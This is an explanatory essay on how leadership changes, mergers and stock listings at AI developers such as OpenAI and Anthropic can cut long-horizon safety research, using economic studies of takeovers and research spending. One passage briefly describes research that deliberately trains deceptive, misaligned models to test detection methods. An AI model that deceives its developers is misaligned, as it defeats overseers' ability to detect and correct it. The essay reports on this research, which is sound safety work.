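# How governance turmoil at AI developers affects long-term safety research

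## Safety research at AI companies and the ways it can be interrupted

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also employ many of the people who study how to keep those systems safe. Some of this work is quick, such as testing a new model for a few weeks before the company decides whether to release it. Long-horizon safety research is work that even the researchers doing it expect to take several years to produce usable results. It needs money, staff and computers that a company could use for something else, and several of these companies have been through upheaval since 2023, losing chief executives, merging, restructuring or preparing to sell shares to the public.

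The best-known case comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that aimed to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The board later fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that by May 2024 OpenAI had dissolved the team into its other research. The order of events suggests that the boardroom fight led to the team's end, but this is hard to establish, as is whether such upheaval regularly cuts long-term research short.

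### What the research consists of

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. An automatic training process sets a language model's billions of numerical weights, and nobody writes down what any of them is for, so researchers try to work it out afterwards. They record the network's activity while it processes text, look for patterns that match a concept or a step of reasoning, then alter those patterns and check whether the output changes as predicted. If this worked well enough, an inspector could look for a dangerous aim directly instead of waiting for the model to act on it.

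Scalable oversight research addresses a weakness in how companies now train models. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward answers that score well. This works only if the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI proposed using AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems, and studying how models trained on tasks people can check behave on tasks they cannot.

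Deceptive behavior is hard to study because a model that deceives well looks like one that does not deceive. One way around this is to train a misaligned model on purpose, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, and see whether the detection methods catch it. Since the researchers planted the fault, they know what the methods should find. Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, said in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP (*Superalignment with Jan Leike*) that the date for the whole program was mid-2027.

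Unlike long-term research, pre-release testing examines what one particular model can do now and ends in a decision about that model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes both kinds of work on its *Research* page. Its Frontier Red Team stress-tests systems to find "the full extent of their current capabilities", while its Alignment group develops ways to keep future models honest and harmless. After a model is released, monitoring software scans its use for signs of misuse. These kinds of work overlap. A detection method that began as long-term research may become a routine test, and the Red Team's work also includes anticipating what comes next. The distinctions still matter for any count of "safety staff" or "safety spending", because a company can hire testers while it underfunds long-term research, and the total will still look healthy.

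### What it needs from its host

A long research program needs a team that stays together, because much of what the team knows is never published, such as which experiments failed, how the internal tools behave, and what a colleague tried two years ago. New staff can relearn this, but it takes time.

Safety research needs access to the newest models. The behavior researchers worry about may appear only in more capable systems, and a method that works on last year's model may fail on this year's. Before release, these models exist only inside the company. Even after release, outsiders can usually send text to a closed model and read its replies, but they cannot examine its weights.

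Safety research also needs compute, the processing capacity, mostly specialized chips, on which companies train, run and study their models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides a developer's chips among customers, safety research and capability research, which aims to make models stronger. A chip in one use is unavailable to the other two. Gan quotes the registration statement for Anthropic's share sale, which describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool", so no chips belong specifically to safety research. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute in the week of July 13–20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

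Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on chips, data centers and similar expenses from July to September 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If the week in July was typical of the quarter, safety research used less than $600 million of that, since research and development is only part of the total. Few universities or charities could replace that much money if a company withdrew it.

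Finally, researchers need permission to publish so that people outside the company can check their findings and build on them. Companies have commercial reasons to refuse. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that companies can restrict what is published even by evaluators they invite in. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had high-level access to Anthropic and could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

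### Governance turmoil and three channels of harm

Governance turmoil is an abrupt change in who controls a company or how it is organized. It includes forced changes of leadership, takeovers, mergers, restructurings and contested changes of legal form, such as a nonprofit's conversion into a business over stakeholders' objections. Many of these events bring a change of control, in which the power to decide the company's budget and leadership passes to someone else. An orderly stock market listing is a borderline case because nobody is ousted, but new owners acquire a claim on the money that pays for research.

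Turmoil can harm a research program through attrition, when researchers resign, are dismissed or stop doing research. This is the easiest kind of harm to see from outside, because researchers, and sometimes their employers, announce departures, and the affiliations on papers change. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that in October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" after they had accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. Counting departures overstates the damage if the company replaces people well, and understates it if those who stay lose the one colleague who understood the experiments.

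Reprioritization can interrupt safety research even when no one leaves. Managers may shift staff, money or their own attention to other work, for example by moving a researcher from interpretability to product development. Outsiders can see this as a change in what the company publishes. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) categorized the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024 and identified potential gaps, including the study of deliberately misaligned models. Repeating this exercise before and after an upheaval would give a rough measure of how priorities changed.

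Counting published papers would be a very rough way to measure a company's safety research. Papers appear months after the work, so a team can keep publishing for a while after losing its budget. A company that stops publishing its research also looks the same as one that has stopped doing it. Counts can contain errors too, as when faulty code led Delaney and Guest to omit relevant papers from an earlier version of theirs. Broad categories also hide differences in what the papers study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which used AI models to classify papers on testing and evaluation, found that only about 15 to 35 percent dealt substantively with problems after a model's release.

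Of the ways safety research can be interrupted, losing compute is the hardest to observe, because a team can keep its name, staff and official mission while its experiments wait in a queue. For years, outsiders learned of such losses only through leaks. OpenAI had promised its Superalignment effort 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, to be spent over four years, but half a dozen people familiar with the work told Fortune (2024) that the team never got it. In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The 6 percent estimate rests on best-effort labels for a single week, as Gan points out, so it cannot show a decline.

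Regular disclosure would help. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests a report every two weeks with an outside auditor. It separates research from the software that screens for misuse, so a company could not pass off monitoring as research. But it counts any computing that makes models even slightly stronger as capability work, including work that also makes them safer. That suits the paper's aim of verifying a slowdown in AI development, but it would misclassify a good part of real safety research.

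How much research does a given loss of compute destroy? Less than a proportional share, in Gan's model. Half of the normal pace of learning continues with no dedicated compute at all, for instance from watching models already in use, and the other half grows with the square root of compute:

y = ½ + ½ √(s/s₀)

Here y is the pace of learning relative to normal, and s/s₀ is the safety share of compute relative to normal. Halving the share slows learning by about 15 percent, and removing it entirely slows learning by half. Gan assumed these values rather than measuring them, and they probably understate the slowdown for interpretability, where researchers have to run a model to study it. The model also assumes that safety knowledge accumulates and reduces every later danger, which seems more robust. An interruption early in a program therefore does more harm than one of the same length near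 the end.

### Four tests for any case

Judging whether governance turmoil caused a cut to safety research requires knowing which came first. For example, if the compute promised to OpenAI's Superalignment team never arrived, the board fight of November 2023 cannot have taken it away, although it may have ended any chance of the team getting it. Goldman and Kahn reported that when Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities "for quite some time". A dispute over safety may also set off the fight for control, in which case both the turmoil and the cut result from the dispute.

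Companies that oust their leaders or sell themselves are often already in trouble and might have cut research even without the turmoil. Turmoil can therefore appear to cause cuts that it didn't, because the companies that went through it already differed from those that did not. This is called a selection effect. The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the affected company with the change at a similar one. Suppose a developer goes from 20 long-horizon safety papers a year to 12 after its chief executive is forced out, while a similar developer with no upheaval goes from 20 to 15 over the same period. If the two companies were otherwise on the same path, 5 of the 8 lost papers would have been lost anyway, so the estimated effect of the turmoil is a loss of 3 papers a year.

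Comparing a troubled AI developer with a calm one can mislead, because there are only a handful of developers and they hire each other's staff. If researchers who leave the troubled company join the calm one, the calm one's output rises because of the turmoil, and the comparison exaggerates the damage. Rapid growth also makes cuts harder to identify. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, by Josh You's account, a small fraction of what it later spent in a single quarter. At a company growing like that, a safety team's share of compute could fall from 10 to 5 percent while the total quadrupled, leaving the team with twice as much as before. Whether that counts as a cut depends on whether the research has to keep up with the models.

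When a company closes a safety program, the field need not lose the research, because it can continue elsewhere. To assemble a collection of safety papers, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) drew on a list of 35 labs, which included companies, nonprofits such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI, university groups and the British government's AI Security Institute. Interpretability research in particular is spread across many institutions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the field's unsolved questions with authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Harvard and several small research organizations, and one author had done the work before joining Anthropic. But departing researchers cannot take unreleased models or chips with them, and a project that depended on those may survive only in a smaller form.

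Closing a safety team may reduce research or only change the organization chart. In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations under a single executive as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, that same month. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A merger could bring safety researchers closer to the people who train the models, but it could also leave them with no manager whose job is to defend their budget. The announcement is compatible with both outcomes. Telling them apart would require information that companies seldom release, such as whether the same people are working on the same questions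 a year later, and with how much compute.

### How far drug companies are a guide

There are too few AI developers, and their upheavals are too recent, to study statistically. Drug research is a sensible place to look for evidence on whether a change of control disturbs long and uncertain work in general. Drug companies have merged and changed hands often enough for economists to compare many cases, and their research resembles long-horizon safety work. A new drug commonly takes more than a decade to develop. Most candidates fail, so a manager who stops a project early can seldom be proved wrong. The staff are specialists whose knowledge of a particular compound or disease is hard to replace.

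The comparison with drug development is weakest where money is involved. A company that loses interest in a patented drug can sell or license it, and because regulators require trials in set phases, outsiders can see whether the project is advancing. An interpretability program usually has no patent or regulatory milestones, and it earns little directly even if it succeeds. Some safety research has commercial value. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* credits applied alignment work with helping to bring OpenAI's and Anthropic's products to prominence, but that is the safety work closest to the product. The drug evidence may well understate the danger to the longest safety projects, because a new owner gives up possible revenue by dropping a promising drug but very little revenue by dropping an interpretability team.

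Other differences favor safety research. Drug companies sometimes make killer acquisitions, buying a company to stop a project that would compete with their own products, but safety research rarely threatens anyone's sales. Others can also build freely on published safety findings, whereas a patent can keep rivals from developing an abandoned drug. And when two drug companies merge, managers look for duplicate projects to close. In AI, that motive applies only when two groups doing the same safety work come under one owner, not when a board replaces a chief executive.

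## Why a change of control should hit long projects first, and why it might not

A company that starts a ten-year research program makes a promise it can seldom put in writing, because nobody knows at the outset which experiments the work will need or what it will find. Economists have several explanations of why companies tend to break such promises when control changes, and a well-developed theory that breaking them is often a good thing. Much of this work grew out of the American takeover wave of the 1980s and concerns airlines, oil companies and teachers, so applying it to AI safety teams requires some care.

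### Unwritten promises

*Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (Shleifer and Summers, 1988) describes a company as a web of long-term contracts, many of them unwritten. An employee spends years learning skills that are useful only at one company and expects a reward later. Once the employee has learned them, the company can gain by withholding the reward.

Existing managers often keep such promises anyway. Shleifer and Summers argue that shareholders choose trustworthy managers because otherwise nobody would accept an unwritten promise. A hostile takeover removes those managers. The new owner, who promised nothing, can cut wages or cancel projects and keep the savings.

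Shleifer and Summers's main example is Carl Icahn's 1985 takeover of the airline TWA. They estimated that lower pay for pilots, machinists and flight attendants saved at least $200 million a year. After discounting future savings and subtracting what the unions received in return, they valued the transfer from workers at $600 million. That was about one and a half times the premium Icahn paid for the shares, so the workers' losses could account for the whole premium, though Shleifer and Summers suspected that TWA also became more efficient.

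A safety researcher is in a similar position to those workers. Knowledge of one developer's internal tools and failed experiments is worth less elsewhere, and the researcher acquires it trusting that the company will still supply chips in three years. That trust often rests on one or two executives. The promise of compute is also unusually easy to break, because a developer can reassign chips from one week to the next without dismissing anyone, whereas Icahn had to bargain with unions.

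The damage can begin before any takeover. Researchers who expect a promise to be broken have reason to choose projects that finish soon, or that teach them skills other employers want. Shleifer and Summers had only anecdotes for this part of the theory, such as former employees of Trans Union, which had merged into another group, saying they would never again trust a large corporation. In a comment printed with their paper, the economist Bengt Holmstrom pointed out that the test is whether workers at companies that might be taken over next have become more cautious, so former Trans Union employees were the wrong group to ask.

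Holmstrom also found a gap in the argument. If shareholders can choose trustworthy managers, they can presumably also dismiss them, and would keep the whole gain instead of sharing it with a raider. He proposed that managers give in to employees to make their own lives comfortable and can't credibly turn tough later, while an outsider arrives with a reputation for toughness. If so, some safety budgets might be concessions to researchers whom a developer is afraid of losing. Such concessions would be hard to tell from real commitments while the old leaders are in place, and a new leader could cut either.

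### Owning research that no contract can specify

Even if the promise is written into a contract, the contract can specify a quantity of compute but not the discovery of a reliable test for deception. *The Management of Innovation* (Aghion and Tirole, 1994) examines who should own an innovation when the parties cannot contract for it in advance, and how ownership affects the number and size of innovations.

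Both the company and the researchers have to contribute. If the company owns everything, it can use a result without further bargaining, which gives it a reason to supply equipment but leaves the researchers with little claim on the reward. Giving the researchers ownership strengthens their incentive but weakens the company's. Ownership should then go to the side whose contribution matters more. Safety research on unreleased models needs both the researchers' ideas and the developer's models and chips, so either choice weakens an incentive the work depends on. Aghion and Tirole also offer a rationale for joint financing of research, which is one way to avoid leaving the decision to a single owner.

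They use the same framework to explain common terms in research employment contracts. Under the "hired for" doctrine, an employer owns the inventions it hired someone to make, and a trailer clause extends the employer's claim to some inventions made after the employee leaves. These terms limit what a departing team can take with it. For safety research, though, owning the result probably matters less than controlling the inputs. After a team publishes a finding, a new chief executive can still withdraw the models it needs for the next one.

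Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, treat universities as a way to commit in advance to letting scientists follow their own interests. They argue that this commitment can be indispensable for early-stage research, while companies have the advantage of focus. The most speculative safety work might therefore belong in universities, but they usually can't give researchers access to unreleased models.

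### Pressure from investors

The mere possibility of a takeover may be enough to hurt a long program. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that managers who care about the share price may neglect the future even when investors are fully rational. This contradicted a common view in the 1980s that such managers have no reason to neglect the future, since investors would notice.

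In his model, managers can raise current earnings by skipping investments that outsiders can't see. Investors expect this and discount every company's earnings, so a company whose manager keeps investing looks worse than it is. As a result, every manager skips good investments, even though investors aren't fooled.

The amount of damage depends on π, the weight managers put on today's share price, and on α₀, how strongly investors read current earnings as a sign of future earnings. If shareholders require a return of r, managers will make a hidden investment only if each dollar brings back at least this much in the next period:

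(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα₀/r)

When π is zero, this reduces to 1 + r. With invented values of 10 percent for r, 5 percent for π and 0.2 for α₀, the required return rises from 10 percent to 27 percent. Managers therefore reject projects with returns between those two figures, even though shareholders would benefit from them.

Stein interprets π as, among other things, the chance of a takeover or the need to sell new shares. An AI developer that raises money repeatedly could therefore be under pressure even if its leadership is stable. But he expects start-ups to suffer less than mature companies, because their current earnings are a poor guide to their future. In the example above, setting α₀ to zero lowers the required return to 16 percent. This is only partly reassuring for AI developers, because their investors may watch revenue growth or test scores instead, and moving chips from interpretability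 to the next model could improve both.

Companies are least likely to cut spending that outsiders can easily see, such as spending on a new factory. That is an argument for publishing figures on safety compute, as Anthropic began to do in September 2026. But a case Stein describes suggests that disclosure may not be enough. The chip maker Analog Devices financed outside technology companies whose losses did not appear in its own income statement until accounting rules changed in 1985. Its yearly investment in them fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its in-house research kept growing. This happened even though Analog reported the new expenses separately, which should have helped investors recognize them as investment. Analog is only one company, though, and other changes may have contributed to the drop.

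### What gets measured

New leaders often set new targets, which can change what a team works on even if its budget stays the same. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate this with proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure, and drill the tested basic skills instead.

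In the simplest version of the model, a person divides a limited amount of attention between two tasks, only one of which can be measured, and will do some work without a bonus. If the employer pays a bonus for the measurable task, the person moves all their attention to it, because an hour spent on the other task earns nothing extra. When the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the other task can be measured perfectly. An employer can also protect the unmeasured work by weakening the rewards for whatever competes with it.

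Long-horizon safety research is the unmeasured task at an AI developer. Testing a model before release produces a result within weeks, and a product launch produces revenue. Three years of searching a model for hidden aims may find nothing, either because the model has none or because the method doesn't work. A chief executive who starts rewarding launches can empty the long program of staff without deciding to end it. Investors can cause the same shift. Aghion and Stein (2008) treat a company's choice between growth and profit margins as a problem of this kind, in which the stock market's emphasis changes over time.

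This argument assumes that the tasks compete. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider tasks where working on one makes the other easier. In that case, a stronger reward for the measurable task helps both. If understanding a model's internals also helps engineers fix its faults, a commercially minded leader might fund more interpretability research, at least the kind that helps with those fixes.

### How the risk grows with a project's length

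Long projects are in more danger even if new leaders treat every project alike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 30 percent chance of a reorganization each year and that a reorganization ends a given program half the time. The yearly risk is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 percent. A one-year project then has an 85 percent chance of surviving, compared with 0.85⁴, or 52 percent, for a four-year program and 0.85¹⁰, or 20 percent, for a ten-year program. Broken promises, investor pressure and new targets are reasons to think that a reorganization is also more likely to end a long program than a short one.

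Programs also end in years without a reorganization, when an idea fails or a key researcher leaves. Suppose 10 percent end this way every year. In a year with a reorganization, 10 percent will end for these ordinary reasons and half of the remaining 90 percent will end because of the reorganization, for a total of 55 percent. Turmoil therefore accounts for 45 of those 55 percentage points. The next table shows how the ordinary cancellations add up over the life of a program.

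| Length of program | Survival with ordinary cancellations only | Survival with turmoil as well | Loss due to turmoil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 90.0% | 76.5% | 13.5 points |
| 4 years | 65.6% | 34.2% | 31.4 points |
| 10 years | 34.9% | 6.9% | 28.0 points |

Ten-year programs almost never survive in this example, but turmoil lowers their survival rate by slightly fewer percentage points than it does for four-year programs, because most ten-year programs would have ended anyway. Someone who looked only at the surviving programs would misjudge how turmoil affects the two groups.

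The calculation also assumes that every company faces the same risk. If half the companies had a 60 percent yearly chance of reorganizing and the other half had none, the average risk would still be 30 percent. But leaving ordinary cancellations aside, 62 percent of programs would survive four years instead of 52 percent, and all the losses would be at the unstable companies.

### The case for disruption

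Some programs ought to end. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argues that managers like to run large organizations and will spend free cash flow on poor projects before they return it to shareholders. Free cash flow is the money left after a company has funded every project worth more than it costs. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, calls Jensen's work on such conflicts between managers and owners "the cornerstone of modern corporate finance".

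Jensen's main evidence comes from oil exploration, which, like research, is long and uncertain work. Crude oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, leaving oil companies with a great deal of cash. They kept exploring even though the returns no longer covered the cost of capital. He cites estimates that each dollar spent on exploration and development brought in reserves worth from less than 60 cents to 90 cents. Share prices tended to fall when oil companies announced more exploration, while in other industries they tended to rise when companies announced more investment.

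Managers found it hard to cancel projects because the people working on them resisted the threat to their careers. In Jensen's account, a takeover attempt creates the crisis that overcomes this resistance. Three large oil mergers brought shareholders gains of more than $17 billion, and fear of a takeover was enough to make some companies cut back.

A safety program could easily become one of these projects. Its founders may have designed it around a kind of model that nobody builds any more, and its failure is hard to prove. Colleagues may be reluctant to say that the work isn't making progress, especially if the company has advertised it. A new research director has no attachment to the program and could move its chips to a more promising safety project, and it would be a mistake to count that as damage from turmoil.

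Still, the theory fits AI developers less well than oil companies. Jensen wrote that the discipline of debt matters less for fast-growing organizations that have profitable projects but no free cash flow, since they must keep persuading investors to fund them. He also measured waste by what shareholders lose, which leaves out any harm that safety research may prevent to people who own no shares. Shleifer and Summers give an example of losses outside the company. After layoffs at steel mills around Youngstown, Ohio, some of them following a takeover, the median price of a used home there fell by 23 percent in one year.

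### How much security exploratory work needs

If disruption can be useful, how much can exploratory research bear? *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) studies a worker who chooses between a familiar method and an untested one over two periods. Suppose the familiar method works half the time. The new one probably works less often, but a success on the first try would raise its estimated success rate to 70 percent. Under Manso's formula, the new method is worth trying even if its initial chance of success is only 42 percent, because the worker can use it again if it succeeds and return to the familiar method if it fails.

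Exploring has this advantage only if there is a second period. If the program had only an even chance of lasting that long, the threshold would rise from 42 to 45 percent. With no second period, it would be 50 percent, and nobody would try a method that looked worse than the familiar one. The benefit of exploring also grows with the number of periods, so frequent reorganizations should do the most harm to research that has the longest left to run.

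Manso found that the best contract for exploratory work tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and commits the employer for the whole period. Job security and timely feedback matter too. In a laboratory experiment, Ederer and Manso found that pay designed this way produced more innovation than fixed wages or ordinary performance pay.

The threat of dismissal has a less certain effect. It discourages people from doing nothing, but it also pushes them toward methods they already know, and in Manso's model either effect can be larger. I read this as support for tolerating failed experiments but not for keeping every program alive, because the contract also includes feedback, which is of little use to an employer that never ends a program.

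### Whether merging a safety team weakens it

A separate safety team can find a serious problem and be unable to make the people who train the models act on it. Merging the team into general research, as OpenAI did in July 2026, could help, because safety researchers might see new models earlier, test their ideas in real training runs and draw on a much larger budget. A hostile executive can also close a separate team with one decision, but would find it harder to remove safety work spread across many projects.

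Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the tasks that are hardest to measure to one person and the easiest to another. The employer can then reward the measurable work strongly without drawing effort away from the rest. They also find that each task should have a single person responsible for it. A merger that asks the same researchers to improve a product and investigate its long-term dangers combines work that Holmstrom and Milgrom would separate.

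Stein also warns that a biotechnology unit inside a mature company may lose funding because the parent needs current earnings, and might do better on its own even though the parent has cash to spare. Neither argument settles the matter. Holmstrom and Milgrom deliberately left out the benefits of combining related tasks, which are the main reason to merge a safety team. I suspect that integration helps the safety work closest to training and endangers the slowest work, so a merger could look successful for several years.

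### Predictions that evidence can test

Both sides expect that projects will often be cancelled after a change of control, but they disagree about which ones, so a count of cancellations can't decide between them. If new leaders are cutting waste, projects with poor results should end regardless of length. If they are breaking promises or responding to investors, long projects should end more often than short ones with equally good results. Testing this requires judgments of each project's quality made before the change of control, because new leaders have a reason to describe the projects they cancelled as failing.

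Whether another organization resumes a cancelled project is also evidence of the project's value. Other organizations would probably hire the team and resume the work often if it was good, but seldom if it was wasteful. A project's not being resumed is weaker evidence of waste in AI safety than in most fields, because the team's new employer may not have the necessary models or chips.

How people behave before an upheaval can also help test these theories. If Shleifer and Summers are right, researchers at a company with unstable control should already be choosing shorter projects and asking for written guarantees. Jensen's theory implies that the threat of a takeover should make managers drop weak projects and leave good long ones alone. Timing would also help separate Stein's explanation from one based on broken promises. Investor pressure can shorten research while the same executives remain,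 whereas promises should be broken after the people who made them leave.

One can judge a merger of safety teams by comparing how different kinds of safety work are faring a few years later. If safety and capability research help each other, both short and long safety projects should continue, and the company should be using their findings to train its models. If the two compete for attention, testing and product-related work should grow while projects without a near deadline disappear.

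## Statistical studies of new chief executives, stock listings and takeover laws

Economists have tested several of these ideas on thousands of ordinary companies. None of the studies concerns AI safety, and they mostly measure spending and patents because few other measures exist for so many firms. They still give a rough idea of which upheavals lead to cuts and how large the cuts are.

### The last years of an outgoing chief executive

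An executive who retires next year will be gone before a ten-year project produces results, but may collect a bonus based on this year's earnings. Accounting rules generally treat research spending as a cost in the year it occurs, so cutting research raises that year's earnings. Dechow and Sloan (1991) found that chief executives in research-heavy industries spent less on research in their final years in office. The cuts were smaller when the executive owned more of the company's stock.

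If AI developers behaved this way, long programs would suffer before any change of leadership, and a comparison of research just before and just after the change would understate the damage. But Murphy and Zimmerman (1993), using Forbes magazine's pay surveys for 1971 to 1989, found no fall in research spending in the departing executive's last years, and found that new chief executives cut research in their first four years. They attributed most of the changes around a succession to poor performance, which can lead to an executive's dismissal and also leave the company with less to spend. Gibbons and Murphy (1992), in *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, expected cuts in an executive's final years because bonuses reward current earnings, but found that spending on research and advertising tended to be largest in those years.

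Whether the board monitors research spending may explain part of the disagreement. *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* points out that investors and directors can see a company's research budget, so a retiring executive can't cut it secretly. It also cites evidence from Cheng (2004) that board compensation committees adjust executives' pay near retirement to discourage such cuts. A safety team at an AI developer has less of this protection because its share of compute is seldom public, and a board that doesn't ask for the figure won't notice if it falls.

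Whether the executive knows the date of departure may also matter. A study of chief executives on fixed-term contracts, summarized in the magazine strategy+business, found that investment at their companies fell by 8 percent in the second-to-last year and by another 9 percent in the last. An executive who expects the board to force a resignation has a similarly short horizon but rarely knows the exact date.

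### What new chief executives cut

Studies of fired chief executives run into the selection effect because most firings happen at troubled companies. A chief executive's sudden death usually has nothing to do with how the company is doing, so economists call it a natural experiment. In a natural experiment, chance or a decision made for unrelated reasons sorts companies into affected and unaffected groups, much as a coin toss sorts patients in a drug trial. The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the sorting had nothing to do with the outcome.

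In *CEO Investment Cycles*, Pan, Wang and Weisbach (2013) studied 5,420 changes of chief executive at 2,991 American public companies between 1980 and 2009. As one check, they used changes caused by death or illness. They measured each company's investment rate, which is its annual spending on acquisitions, buildings and equipment divided by the value of the property and equipment it already owns. The rate was about 6 percentage points lower in a chief executive's first three years than in later years.

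The median investment rate was 24 percent, so Pan and colleagues describe the drop as a quarter of normal investment. But a few companies with very high rates raise the average to 67 percent, and the drop is only about a tenth of that. The paper's comparison with recessions is probably easier to interpret. Having a new chief executive lowered investment by about as much as a recession did.

Companies were also more likely to sell assets or discontinue an operation soon after a new chief executive arrived. The chance was 21.2 percent in the year after the arrival and had fallen to 13.7 percent by the eighth year. The number of employees grew 2.2 percentage points a year more slowly in the first three years, when the median company was growing by 3 percent.

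Trouble at the company can't fully explain the drop in investment. Investment was also lower when the new chief executive replaced a retiring leader at a healthy company, and when the other top executives all kept their jobs. The 130 changes caused by death or illness are the cleanest natural experiment in the set. Investment was lower after these too, but there were too few cases for the result to be statistically significant on its own. In the 319 cases where press reports indicated that the company had forced its chief executive out, the drop was 12.4 points, about twice the usual size. This larger drop is harder to interpret, because the crisis that led to the firing could have reduced investment by itself.

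Pan and colleagues also looked at which business units new chief executives got rid of. The extra closures in the first three years came from units that the previous chief executive had set up and that ranked in the bottom tenth for operating profit. New leaders made fewer such cuts if they had belonged to the old management team, or if the old managers still had a strong presence on the board. Units that the previous chief executive had set up late in office were more likely to close right after the succession than those set up early.

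This is close to what Jensen would predict, which is that executives protect their own mistakes and their successors undo them. Weisbach (1995), in *CEO Turnover and the Firms Investment Decisions*, had earlier found that companies became more likely to sell a bad acquisition when they changed chief executive. The increase was about the same whether the previous chief executive had retired at 65 or resigned. The sample was very small, though, and Pan and colleagues note that only ten of the sales in it followed a change of chief executive.

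Companies tend to invest more, and choose their investments less well, the longer a chief executive stays. The published version of the larger study, Pan, Wang and Weisbach (2016), attributes this to conflicts of interest between managers and owners, and the draft links it to the share of directors who joined the board during the executive's tenure. A new chief executive's cuts may well correct overinvestment.

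A new leader's cuts could hit a safety team whether or not its work was good. The study tracked units that had sales and ranked them by profit. A safety team has no sales and would rank last every year, so a new leader looking for losses among the predecessor's projects couldn't tell a failed program from a promising one. This is an inference, because Pan and colleagues didn't count research spending as investment. The closest evidence on research budgets is the four years of cuts in Murphy and Zimmerman's data, which they attributed mostly to poor performance.

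### What executives admit to

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed about 400 executives, mostly heads of finance. About 80 percent said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism* cites another finding from the survey, that 78 percent were willing to sacrifice long-term value to beat the market's expectations.

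The answers are probably honest, since executives have little reason to falsely claim they would damage their own companies. But it is hard to estimate from the answers how much they would cut, because an executive who would postpone buying a few instruments and one who would close a laboratory both count as a yes. The question about spending also combined research with advertising and maintenance, which companies can usually cut and restore more easily. The survey is good evidence that managers feel the pressure in Stein's model, but it doesn't show how often they give in to it, or whether they cut a ten-year program before a one-year project when they do.

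### Companies that listed and companies that almost did

Selling shares to the public is less disruptive than a firing, and the same people can stay in charge. But it brings in many new owners who follow the company's earnings, so its effect on research matters for AI developers that are selling shares, such as Anthropic.

The effect of a stock listing on research is difficult to measure because companies often list just after a breakthrough. Their research may look worse in the following years because breakthroughs are rare. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, therefore compared companies that listed with companies that filed to list but then withdrew. The sample in an earlier draft, Bernstein (2011), included 1,488 companies that listed and 323 that withdrew, from filings between 1985 and 2003. Before filing, both groups had been producing unusually good patents,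 which other inventors cited 80 to 90 percent more often than comparable ones.

The companies that withdrew may still have had worse prospects, and Bernstein used stock market movements to address this. After filing, a company spends a few months gauging investors' interest, and it often withdraws if share prices in general fall during that time. In the two months after filing, the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, rose by an average of 3 percent for companies that went ahead and fell by an average of 6 percent for those that withdrew. A brief fall in the whole market has no obvious connection to how well one company's inventors will work over the next five years, so it can substitute for the coin toss.

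Bernstein's draft explains the method with three types of company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strong companies score 160 for research quality if they stay private, middling companies 100 and weak ones 40. Listing lowers any company's score by 40 points. Strong companies list whatever the market does, weak ones always withdraw, and middling ones list only if the market rises.

| Company | Rising market | Falling market |
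| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | Lists, scores 120 | Lists, scores 120 |
| Middling | Lists, scores 60 | Withdraws, scores 100 |
| Weak | Withdraws, scores 40 | Withdraws, scores 40 |
| Average | 73.3 | 86.7 |

Bernstein's method compares the two columns, and the average score is 13.3 points lower when the market rises. A rising market changes the decision of only one company in three, so listing must lower that company's score by three times as much, or 40 points. Simply comparing the companies that list, which score 100 on average, with those that withdraw, which score 60, would wrongly suggest that listing improves research.

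Bernstein found that listing on a stock exchange reduced citations to a company's new patents by about 40 percent over five years. Bernstein's 2011 draft gave an estimate of 50 percent. The number of patents did not change, so the companies seem to have kept doing research but moved to more conventional projects.

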